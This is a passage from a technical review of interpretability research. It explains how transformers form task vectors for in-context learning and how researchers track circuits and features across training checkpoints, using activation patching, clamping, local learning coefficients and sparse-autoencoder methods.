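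The researchers brought the real task closer to this case by making the matching example identical to the query image, instead of another drawing of the same character. This makes matching easier without changing how hard the labels are to memorise. Copying then persisted in the small transformer. It also showed no sign of fading in 12-layer transformers, but this result is less conclusive because copying had only partly faded when models of that size were trained on ordinary data.

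## How does training build a task vector?

The circuit that memorises Markov chains uses a task vector to identify each chain, and language models form similar vectors from the examples in a prompt. When researchers move one of these vectors to another prompt, the model performs the same task there.

Researchers first extracted task vectors from fully trained language models. Later studies test each small model at several points in training, which gives better evidence about how the vectors form.

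Ilharco and colleagues coined the term "task vector" for a direction in the space of a model's weights, such as the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning on a task. Adding that difference to the weights changes the model for every prompt. The task vectors in this section are activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt without changing its weights.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

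Hendel and colleagues proposed that a language model completes a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" in two stages. The earlier layers condense the examples *S* into a vector θ, and the later layers apply θ to the query *x*:

answer = f(x; θ(S)).

In an ordinary run, the two stages are hard to separate. The early layers at the last arrow can attend to "Corn", so θ might contain information about the query. The later layers can also attend to the examples again, so they might not depend on θ.

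The researchers dealt with the first problem with a dummy query. They ran the model on the examples followed by "Plum →" and saved the activation at the last arrow after layer L as θ. To solve the second, they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation at layer L with θ. The later layers could still attend to "Corn", but their only information about the task came from θ.

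They tested this on 18 tasks, including translation, grammar and factual knowledge, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The procedure kept about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with the full prompt, while models given neither examples nor θ reached only 10–20%. The procedure worked best at a similar intermediate layer in every model.

A second experiment tested whether the model relies on θ when it can also see examples. The researchers showed the model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. In one pair of tasks, the examples called for the last item in a list, while the vector was for the first item. The model gave the first item 78% of the time. In the other two pairs, it followed the inserted vector 77% and 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that the later layers take the task mainly from the vector.

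The vector probably depends at least partly on the query. Vectors from different examples and dummy queries formed a separate cluster for each task, so the choice of query matters little. But the method worked poorly when the researchers blocked attention to the query instead of using a dummy.

### The heads that carry the task

Only attention heads move information between positions, so some of them must carry information about the task to the last token. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for these heads by testing each one's effect on the answer.

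They first averaged a head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, which no longer showed a consistent task, and replaced the head's output with that average. The head's effect is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer:

effect = P(correct | shuffled prompt, output replaced) − P(correct | shuffled prompt).

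In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they selected the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks, out of 448. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is its function vector:

v_task = Σ (average output of head h on that task), summed over the selected heads.

The researchers added this vector to the activation at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The results below are averages over six tasks, including giving antonyms and naming capitals.

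| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Shuffled labels | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Shuffled labels | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These percentages cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector restores.

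Selecting the heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of the whole activation, GPT-J's accuracy without examples rose only to 9.5%. This doesn't directly test Hendel and colleagues' method, which replaces the activation rather than adding to it.

A function vector seems to trigger a computation in later layers. Adding it late in the network has much less effect, presumably because too few layers remain to carry out that computation. The vector also contains more than a list of likely answers. Todd and colleagues passed the antonym vector through the model's output layer to get a probability for each word, then built a new vector that matched the probabilities of the top 100 words. The new vector produced correct antonyms only 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original.

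The selected heads attend mainly to the outputs (labels) in the examples, as does the second layer of the full-context circuit. But a label's position can hold any information that earlier layers wrote there, so the attention pattern doesn't show what the heads read or how it got there.

### Encode, pool, decode

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that their circuits help explain how a model forms task vectors. The idea is reasonable, because the full-context circuit brings information from all the pairs to the query's position. But they did not extract a task vector from their small transformer or patch one into another prompt. Their evidence, attention patterns and accuracy, does not show that a single activation in their transformer can switch it from one task to another.

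The Markov-chain experiments in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* do include such a patch. Gibson and colleagues describe the memorising circuit 2-Mem as an encoder, a pooling step and a decoder:

φ_n = (1/n) Σ λ(s_{i−1}, s_i), summed over i from 1 to n,

prediction = ψ(s_n, φ_n).

Here λ is the first MLP's encoding of a neighbouring pair, φ is the task vector that the second attention layer computes by averaging, and ψ is the second MLP.

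The encoding has to be non-linear, or the average would lose the information about pairs. For example, the sequence A A B B A contains the pairs AA, AB, BB and BA, while A B A B A contains AB and BA twice each. In both sequences, two pairs start with A and two with B, and two end with A and two with B. A linear encoding adds one vector for the first member of a pair and another for the second, so its average is the same for both sequences. The MLP can give AA a vector that is not such a sum, which makes the averages differ.

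Averaging suits this task because the evidence for each chain is a product of transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over pairs. If λ listed a pair's log-probability under every stored chain, the average over pairs would give each chain's log evidence divided by the number of pairs. The real network can't do exactly this when it stores more chains than it has dimensions (64 in the main experiments), so it must use a more compressed code.

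Gibson and colleagues tested whether φ acts as a task vector. They saved the output of the second attention layer on a sequence from one chain and inserted it, position by position, while the model read a sequence from another chain. The model then applied the first chain's transition probabilities to the current state of the second sequence. The output of a model trained on 128 chains closely matched that of a predictor that combines the two sequences in this way. This is direct causal evidence that the pooled vector determines which chain the network uses.

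The same patch works earlier in training, when the network uses 1-Mem and identifies chains by how often each state occurs, but the vector then comes from the first attention layer. A network that moves from 1-Mem to 2-Mem therefore already has a task vector when it begins to use pairs. Further training seems to move the vector to the second layer and build it from better evidence. The researchers patched the two circuits separately, so how one vector replaces the other remains unclear.

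### What the vector contains

The vectors also become easier to tell apart during training. In a model trained on 64 chains, vectors from different chains form diffuse, overlapping clouds early on and well-separated clusters later.

Gibson and colleagues measured this with mutual information, the amount that one variable tells about another:

I(chain; φ) = H(φ) − H(φ | chain),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With K equally likely chains, φ can provide at most log₂ K bits about which one produced the sequence, or 7 bits for 128 chains. The estimate grew towards this limit during training, so training improves the encoding as well as the decoder that uses it.

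The researchers estimated this growth rather than measuring it from the network's actual task vectors. They recorded the first MLP's output for every possible pair, then calculated how averages of these outputs would vary, assuming that they follow a Gaussian distribution. They left out the 64-chain model because its estimate fell late in training, probably due to the method.

A vector that identifies the chain could hold the frequencies of the pairs, from which the second MLP would compute the chain. Or it could already represent the posterior, which is the probability of each stored chain given the sequence (for instance, 70% for one chain and 30% for another).

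To distinguish these, Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict the chain's identity and the pair frequencies from the transformer's vectors. A vector optimised for one will also carry some information about the other, so they built comparison vectors optimised for each. The decoders never recovered the pair frequencies more accurately from the transformer's vectors than from vectors optimised to identify chains. As long as there weren't too many chains for the width of the network, they recovered the chain more accurately from the transformer's vectors than from vectors optimised for pair frequencies. Within that range, this is good evidence that the transformer's vector represents a posterior over tasks.

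### The same steps in the full-context circuit

Judging from the attention patterns and the Markov-chain experiments, the full-context circuit appears to follow a similar sequence of steps, but no experiment has shown that the two circuits work the same way.

| Step | Full-context circuit | Encode-pool-decode circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Join | Each label attends to its item | Each state attends to the previous one |
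| Encode | No separate MLP in the basic model | The first MLP encodes each pair |
| Pool | The query attends to the labels' positions | The current position attends across the sequence |
| Decode | The MLP classifier uses the pooled information and the query | The second MLP uses the pooled vector and the current state |

The biggest difference is in how the pairs are encoded. The basic model of Minegishi and colleagues has no MLP between its attention layers, so it can't encode the pairs non-linearly before pooling them. It has to preserve the pairing through attention weights that vary between examples. They also trained a standard transformer, where an MLP could encode each pair before pooling. That would make the parallel closer.

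Researchers could use activation patching to test whether the full-context circuit forms a task vector. In the toy version of the task, a shoe has label 4 under task A and label 1 under task B. They could save the second attention layer's output at the query's position in a task B prompt that ends with a hat, then insert it into a task A prompt that ends with a shoe. If the output is a task vector, the model's answer should change from 4 to 1. If the answer becomes the hat's label under task B, or makes no sense, the output must depend on the query as well as the task.

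Running the test at many checkpoints would show when the task vector forms. The semi-context circuit might also pass the test if the patch is applied in the first layer, because that circuit also gathers evidence about the task from several positions.

### Recognising a task or learning one

Even a successful patch wouldn't show that the small transformer can learn a new task from a prompt, because the experiment's design makes this impossible in nearly all cases. Suppose the model receives four pairs from a new task that assigns labels at random. If the query's class is among the four examples, the model can copy its label. Otherwise, the examples give no information about the query's label, so no model could do better than guess, with an accuracy of 1 in 32.

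Four labels in the context contain too little information to specify a new random mapping, so the full-context circuit recognises stored tasks rather than learning new ones. Specifying one of 32 labels takes 5 bits, so a random mapping for 64 classes takes 320 bits, and four labels provide at most 20. Choosing among three stored tasks takes less than 2 bits (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6), which one or two pairs can usually provide.

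Task learning is possible when the prompt itself contains enough evidence about the answer, as a sequence from a Markov chain does. In linear regression, the same weights produce every output in the prompt, so a model can infer them from a few examples and predict the output for a new input.

A task vector can support learning as well as recognition. Gibson and colleagues trained their simplified encode-pool-decode network, which has no induction head, on varying numbers of chains. With enough chains and at least about 100 dimensions in φ, it predicted sequences from unseen chains nearly as well as the ideal method, 2-Gen. A chain over ten states has 100 transition probabilities, so a vector of that size is large enough to describe the chain rather than only identify it. With few training chains, the network memorised them even when φ was that large.

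Finding a task vector in a language model doesn't settle whether the model is selecting a mapping it already knows or learning one from the prompt. The vector for "country to capital" probably selects a relation that the weights already store, since the examples don't contain the capital of a new country. When large models learn arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", the prompt has to supply part of the mapping. A task vector could carry that information too, but showing this would require patching vectors from tasks with arbitrary labels.

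### How encoding and decoding develop together

*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) tracks both recognition and learning as a small, 12-layer transformer trains on linear regression. Each prompt has 16 inputs, of which only four affect the output. These four always form one of four fixed, non-overlapping groups, so the model can recognise the group. It has to learn the weights on those inputs from the examples, because they are new in every prompt.

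Identifying the group narrows the relevant inputs to four, so the model needs only about four examples to find their weights, when it might otherwise need as many as 16.

Han and colleagues describe in-context learning as an encoder that infers the task *z* from the examples *D* and a decoder that applies it:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z | D), summed over the possible tasks z.

The loss fell in stages. At first, the activations for all four groups overlapped, and the model's errors resembled those of a general method that considers all 16 inputs. Then one group separated from the other three, and the model began to treat it as a problem with four inputs. Later the remaining groups separated, and the model came close to the lowest possible error on all of them. The four groups are equally difficult, so difficulty doesn't explain why one separated first.

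The researchers tested these stages by replacing one group's activations in layer 5 with another group's average. When only one group had separated, swapping activations among the other three had little effect, but swapping between the separate group and any of the three greatly increased the error. After all four had separated, every swap greatly increased the error. The later layers had therefore learned to treat the groups differently as their activations separated.

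Han and colleagues conclude that encoding and decoding depend on each other. This is plausible because separating the groups helps little until later layers treat them differently, which those layers can't do while the groups look alike. But the patches show only that both had developed by the same two points in training. A stronger test would slow learning in the early layers and measure whether the later layers also take longer to specialise.

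Separate task vectors didn't always form in the small model. When two groups shared some inputs, their activations never fully separated, and their losses fell together. In another experiment, the model learned several kinds of regression that it could solve in much the same way. Their activations overlapped heavily, and removing attention heads one at a time showed that the same heads mattered for several of them. Training seems to separate tasks only as far as this improves the model's answers.

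Han and colleagues report a similar link in trained language models. The more clearly a model's activations separate related tasks, such as finding the first noun or the first verb in a sentence, the better it performs them. Fine-tuning the earlier layers could also improve performance more than fine-tuning the later ones, which suggests that identifying the task was often the harder part. In the Markov-chain network, which had to store many chains, the decoder was the main limit. Which half limits performance may therefore depend on how similar the tasks are and how many the model has to store.

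### Why ordinary training may leave the vector weak

A model can infer tasks well without storing them in one place. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on problems such as linear regression with six inputs, using up to 63 examples per prompt. They then saved an activation after a model had read some examples and inserted it into a prompt with only a query. With the inserted activation, a three-layer model had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random guessing, but it did somewhat better with the examples themselves.

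The vectors appeared only with one prompt format, in which a placeholder token came at the start and nothing separated an input from its output. When Yang and colleagues put an extra token between input and output, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, they found no sign of a task vector there. They suggest that a language model has learned what an arrow means and uses it to summarise the task. In a network trained from scratch, the extra token has no meaning, and the fixed positions already show which numbers are inputs.

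The vectors were clearest in fairly shallow models and became less distinct with more layers. In deeper models, the information about the task may be spread over several layers, so copying one activation would move only part of it. The vectors were also clearest when the prompt had roughly enough examples that adding more no longer reduced the error, and less clear in longer prompts. This second pattern concerns the length of the prompt, not the stage of training.

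Yang and colleagues added a second term, the task vector prompting loss, to the training loss. Normal training teaches the model to answer correctly when it can see the examples, and the added term also trains it to answer from just the query and the extracted vector. This forces the model to encode the task in a chosen layer, separately from the query. The vector then worked about as well as a prompt with many examples, and performance with ordinary prompts stayed about the same.

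The result suggests that in-context learning doesn't require a strong, portable task vector. Ordinary training rewards the right answer regardless of how the network represents the task. A failed patch is therefore weak evidence that a network hasn't inferred the task, because the researchers may have moved only part of the information about the task.

### What one vector cannot express

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. This would seriously limit what the vector could express if the model combined only the items and labels themselves. For example, the prompt "hot → cold, cold → hot" shows opposites and "hot → hot, cold → cold" shows copying, but the average item and the average label are the same in both, so an equally weighted combination could not distinguish the tasks.

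A network can avoid this problem by encoding each example before combining them. In linear regression, for instance, the best-fitting weights are

w = (Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹ Σ x y,

so a network that first computes *xxᵀ* and *xy* for every example loses nothing by adding them up. For six inputs, the two sums contain 27 different numbers, which fit easily into one activation. The size of the vector becomes a limit when the mapping is larger. An arbitrary assignment of labels to thousands of items would not fit, however the network encoded it, unless the weights already stored the assignment.

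Function vectors do less well on tasks that combine two operations. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists of words and asked it to transform the last one, for example by naming the capital of the last country. They compared three methods: ten examples in the prompt, a function vector extracted from such prompts, and a vector assembled from simpler tasks. For capitals, the assembled vector was

v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first).

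| Operation on the last word | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Assembled vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capitals, the assembled vector did better than the examples, so parts of some task vectors can be added and subtracted like separate instructions. For plurals and past tenses, both the assembled and extracted vectors fell far short of the accuracy the model reached with examples, so the extracted vector must have missed much of what the model used.

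A single vector might still be able to represent these tasks, because Todd and colleagues used the same ten heads for every task, and choosing a word from a list may depend on other heads. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* also cites evidence that task vectors work better when they combine activations from several layers and several arrows. Both points suggest that a vector taken from one place can leave out information the model uses when it reads the full prompt.

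## How can a circuit be followed from one checkpoint to the next?

If a task vector works at one checkpoint and fails at an earlier one, something formed in between. Comparing the two doesn't show when it formed, how quickly, or what it replaced. To find out, researchers repeat the measurement at many checkpoints, and they need to know that they are measuring the same circuit each time. This is difficult because a role can pass from one attention head to another while the model's answers stay the same.

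Some methods follow a circuit that researchers have already identified. Others detect that the network has changed without showing which circuit is responsible.

### How often to save the model

Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, because each model comes with 154 checkpoints. These cover step 0, every power of two from 1 to 512, and every 1,000th step up to 143,000. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens.

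Pythia's early checkpoints are close together because early changes are fast, but there are still gaps. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which would be steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia. Only one checkpoint, step 2,000, is in that range.

Wide gaps between checkpoints can make gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a head's induction score rises steadily from 0 at step 1,000 to 1 at step 2,000, while in another model the score stays at 0 until step 1,500 and then jumps to 1. Checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 show the same scores for both models. Researchers who train their own model can distinguish the two cases by restarting from the last checkpoint before the change, with the same data in the same order, and saving every few steps.

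Cheap measurements of the whole network can show where to save more often. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's activations vary in. If p_i is the share of the variance along direction *i*, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Variance spread evenly over ten directions gives 10, but if one direction has 90% of the variance and the other nine share the rest, the result is about 1.7.

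In Pythia and OLMo models, the loss fell almost steadily, while the effective rank collapsed during the first steps, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again. As the rank grew, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. These changes in rank are a useful sign that the models were changing in ways not visible in the loss, but they aren't enough to identify which circuits changed.

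### Finding the circuit again at each checkpoint

The most direct way to follow a circuit is to search for it from scratch at every checkpoint. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this for four simple tasks in Pythia models. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". The researchers measured performance as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". They also used a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John".

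They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge wherever one component uses another's output. The exact way to test an edge is to replace its value with the one from the corrupted prompt, but this takes a separate run for every edge, which is too slow for a large graph and many checkpoints.

Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient:

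effect of an edge ≈ (a_corrupted − a_original) · ∂m/∂a,

where *a* is what the edge carries and *m* is the performance measure. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges. A single gradient can mislead when performance doesn't change in proportion to *a*, so Tigges and colleagues used a version that averages gradients between the original and corrupted values. They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted everything else.

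A simple way to compare the circuits from two checkpoints, A and B, is their overlap, also known as Jaccard similarity:

overlap = (components in both A and B) / (components in either).

If two circuits have ten components each and share eight, their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. The overlap can fall even when little has changed, because a component near the cut-off may be in the circuit at one checkpoint and out of it at the next.

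It can also fall because a role has moved from one head to another. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one head began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still do the task.

Tigges and colleagues therefore compared the circuits by function as well. They first worked out the algorithm in the fully trained model. Induction heads detect the repeated name, a second group of heads passes on which name to avoid, and a third group uses this to copy the other name. For each of these steps, they calculated

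importance = (effect of ablating the heads that do this step) / (effect of ablating every component that could affect the next step).

These scores were generally above 50% and did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. This is good evidence that the algorithm persisted even as the heads that carried it out changed.

The test is weaker evidence that no other algorithm came before the final circuit's, because the researchers defined the steps from that circuit and applied the test only after all the types of head had appeared. On the in-context meta-learning task, the same procedure could follow the full-context circuit but miss the semi-context circuit before it. Finding an earlier mechanism requires reverse-engineering an early checkpoint too.

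Very early checkpoints are hard to analyse this way. When a model can barely do a task, 80% of its performance is close to zero, so an almost arbitrary set of edges might reach it. Tigges and colleagues warn that the circuits found at these checkpoints are generally not meaningful.

When several heads do the same job, removing one at a time can understate what each can do. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a small transformer with eight heads in its second layer to copy labels from the prompt. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other head had almost no effect. But the strongest head reached about 98% accuracy on its own, and so did the other seven together. Keeping one head and removing the rest is therefore a useful test at each checkpoint.

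### Fixing one part while the rest learns

Checkpoints show the order in which the parts of a circuit form, but not whether one part delays another. The 2024 experiments that preceded the same group's work on coopetition tested this with a method called clamping. From the start of training, the researchers held an activation at the value it would have in a finished circuit while the rest of the network learned.

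The model again labelled handwritten characters from two examples, but the labels were new and random in every prompt, so it had to copy a label from the examples. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% while it guessed between the two labels, then jumped to nearly 100%.

A simple calculation shows why fixing one part can help. Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, and works perfectly when their product is 1. With the loss ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes *a* at the rate

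da/dt = bc(1 − abc).

If *a*, *b* and *c* all start at 0.01, then *bc* is 0.0001 and *a* hardly moves. *b* and *c* hardly move either, so the network stays on a plateau for about 100 units of time. Fixing *c* at 1 shortens the plateau to about 5 units. With both *b* and *c* fixed at 1, there is no plateau, and *a* approaches its final value smoothly. A smooth curve therefore suggests that only one part is still learning.

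Singh and colleagues used this reasoning to divide the induction circuit into parts.

| What they fixed in its finished form | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step, including what it copies forward | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
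| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying the label | Nearly smooth |
| Everything needed to find the right label | Smooth |

They concluded that three parts interact to produce the jump: the previous-token step, the match between the query and an earlier item, and the copying of the label. Researchers had often assumed that copying was easy to learn.

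Using more classes of character or more labels made the jump come later. The loss curve of an ordinary run shows only this delay, but clamping showed which part of the circuit slowed down. With the other parts fixed, more classes slowed the matching but not the copying, and more labels did the reverse.

These results are strong evidence about how the parts affect each other's learning, because the researchers changed one part and observed the others. But a clamped part works perfectly from the start instead of forming slowly, so the clamped networks don't show how long each part takes to learn in an ordinary run. The method also requires researchers to know the circuit in advance.

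Clamping could help show which part of the full-context circuit is slow to learn. Minegishi and colleagues removed all attention connections except those the circuit uses, but their network still had to learn how strongly to use each one. Researchers could instead fix the first layer's attention from each label to its item at full strength and leave the other connections in place. If the network then skipped the 75% plateau, the slow part was probably learning to join items and labels.

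### How tightly the loss constrains the weights

Researchers can use the local learning coefficient (LLC) to detect a change during training without knowing the circuit. The LLC measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near their current values. Some changes to the weights don't affect the loss, such as changes to a head that the network doesn't use.

Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the current loss. When ε is small,

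V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC. If there is one weight *w* and the loss is w², the allowed range runs from −√ε to √ε. Its length is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the valley has a flatter bottom and λ is only 1/4. A weight that has no effect adds nothing to λ. A low LLC therefore means that the weights are loosely constrained, which researchers interpret as a simpler solution.

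Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. Starting from the checkpoint's weights w*, a program repeatedly takes a small step that tends to lower the loss, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards w*. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*),

where *n* is the number of data samples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours a low loss. If the weights are loosely constrained, they can move around without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

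In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They placed a stage boundary wherever the smoothed LLC curve flattened out, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
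|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |

In LM1, the model used only the current token, much as the non-context circuit uses only the query. During LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to use a shared part of the residual stream. The researchers could not yet measure any sign of the circuit in the model's attention or predictions, so attention metrics alone would have missed this early stage.

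The idea of dividing training at these boundaries comes from Bayesian statistics. With *n* data points, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of roughly

n × loss + λ log n.

The first term grows faster with more data, which gives the same trade-off as in the loss-complexity account of Wurgaft and colleagues. But gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and the comparison doesn't explain why the LLC fell during LM3.

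In a second transformer, trained on linear regression, the LLC revealed a change that the average loss hid. After about 40,000 steps, this model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The LLC fell over the same period, and many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero.

The link between the stages and the changes inside the models is plausible, and similar stages appeared in runs with other random seeds. But Hoogland and colleagues chose the stage boundaries first and then looked for changes that fitted them, and a match found this way is weaker evidence than a change predicted beforehand. The theory also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training.

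### An LLC for each head

The LLC of a whole model doesn't show which part of the network changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated the LLC for one attention head at a time in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, varying only that head's weights during sampling. They could also calculate the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code, to see how much the head mattered for that text.

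In a similar two-layer language model, the heads' curves started out alike and then diverged. An automatic method grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, and its groups matched those made by classifying the heads by function, such as previous-token heads and induction heads. The method had no information about their functions, so the match is good evidence that heads with different functions develop differently.

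Two induction heads had almost the same LLC on general text at the end of training, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. To test this, they ablated each head and found where the model's predictions worsened most. As expected, ablating the head with the higher LLC on code more often did the most damage at places with punctuation and special characters than ablating the other head did.

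A head can have a low per-head LLC because it follows a simple rule, as the induction heads did, or because it does nothing. Wang and colleagues caution that the estimates may be inaccurate, although they expect the ranking of the heads to be right. The per-head LLC is therefore most useful for choosing which heads to test by ablation.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Heads are not always the best unit to follow, because one head can do several jobs. Researchers can instead follow features, which often respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations into these features. It has a large dictionary of features and uses only a few to describe any one activation. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder at every checkpoint, feature 500 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 500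 in the next.

A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It reads the activations x_c from every checkpoint *c* and calculates a single list of feature strengths **f**. It then uses this list to reconstruct each checkpoint's activation:

x̂_c = W_c f + b_c.

Each checkpoint has its own matrix W_c, so the same feature can point in different directions at different checkpoints. Training minimises

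Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖W_{c,i}‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features by the length of their directions, so a feature's direction tends to shrink to zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help reduce the reconstruction error.

The length of its direction shows whether a feature is present at a checkpoint, but not whether the model uses it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, added a measure of this. They estimated the indirect effect (IE) of each feature, which is how much setting it to zero reduces the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint *c* is then

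|IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|).

They applied this to subject-verb agreement in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The model's accuracy rose from about chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Three features show how the model changed:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
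| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular pieces of words generally became less important, while features for grammatical categories became more important. Much of this happened after accuracy had levelled off, so the model was still changing how it did the task.

The relative effect doesn't show the size or sign of a feature's original effect. A feature that matters at only one checkpoint scores 1, whether its effect there is small or large. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the next seems equally important to the task at both. Researchers should therefore report the original effects too. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients, so removing a feature might have a different effect.

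Crosscoders also follow features rather than circuits. These crosscoders covered only the middle layer, so they show that a feature for plural nouns became important, but not which heads and MLP layers produced it. Bayazit and colleagues suggest extending the method to circuits.

### Matching separate dictionaries

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, took the other approach. They trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched the features afterwards. They recorded how strongly each feature responded at 20,000 positions in a text sample, then paired the features at neighbouring checkpoints to maximise the total correlation. They counted a pair as the same feature if its correlation was at least 0.5. Otherwise, they said the old feature had "died" and the new one had been "born".

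About 50 features in each model were stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. The researchers call them persistent carriers. To test their importance, they removed all of them at once from four layers and measured the increase in the loss.

They compared this with two other sets of features of about the same size. They had arranged the features in a hierarchy, placing one feature above another if it responded in most of the same places and also in others. The features in one comparison set came from the same levels of the hierarchy as the carriers but had not persisted. Those in the other came from the lowest level and responded about as often as the carriers. The table gives the increase in loss in nats, with 95% intervals.

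| Features removed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Same level, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Lowest level | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, the persistent features clearly mattered more than both other sets. In the smaller model, the intervals for persistent and non-persistent features overlap considerably, so the evidence that persistence itself matters is weaker. Most of the damage also came from carriers that handle low-level details of the text, such as the boundaries between bytes. These features may persist because they depend on properties of the text that stay the same throughout training.

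The carriers' response patterns changed little after step 1,000, but their directions in activation space kept changing long afterwards. Matching features by direction would therefore have failed to track many of the carriers.

The main weakness of this method is that a failed match doesn't prove that the model changed. If one autoencoder has a single feature for plural nouns and the next splits it into two, Stecher and colleagues would count at least one birth even if the model were the same.

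Counting failed matches as births could distort the finding that features were born about 40 times faster per step in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. The next interval is 9,000 steps long, and later ones are between 23,000 and 40,000. If every interval had the same number of failed matches, the birth rate would seem to fall ninefold after the first interval and further after that. The model probably does change faster early in training, but 40 may exaggerate the difference. The study also has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so it can't show what happened within that period.

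Crosscoders and separate autoencoders both learn by reconstructing activations, but much of an activation may have little effect on the model's predictions. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) tested this at eight checkpoints of seven models. The study broke activations into components and looked for a small set that was enough to reconstruct the activations, and another that was enough to preserve the model's predictions. Reconstruction typically took 73% of the available components, while preserving predictions took only 6.6% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

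The percentages depend on how strongly the search favoured small sets, but the gap is large enough that a feature's presence in a dictionary should not count as evidence that the model uses it. Researchers need to intervene on the feature at each checkpoint to find out.

### Testing whether a change is abrupt

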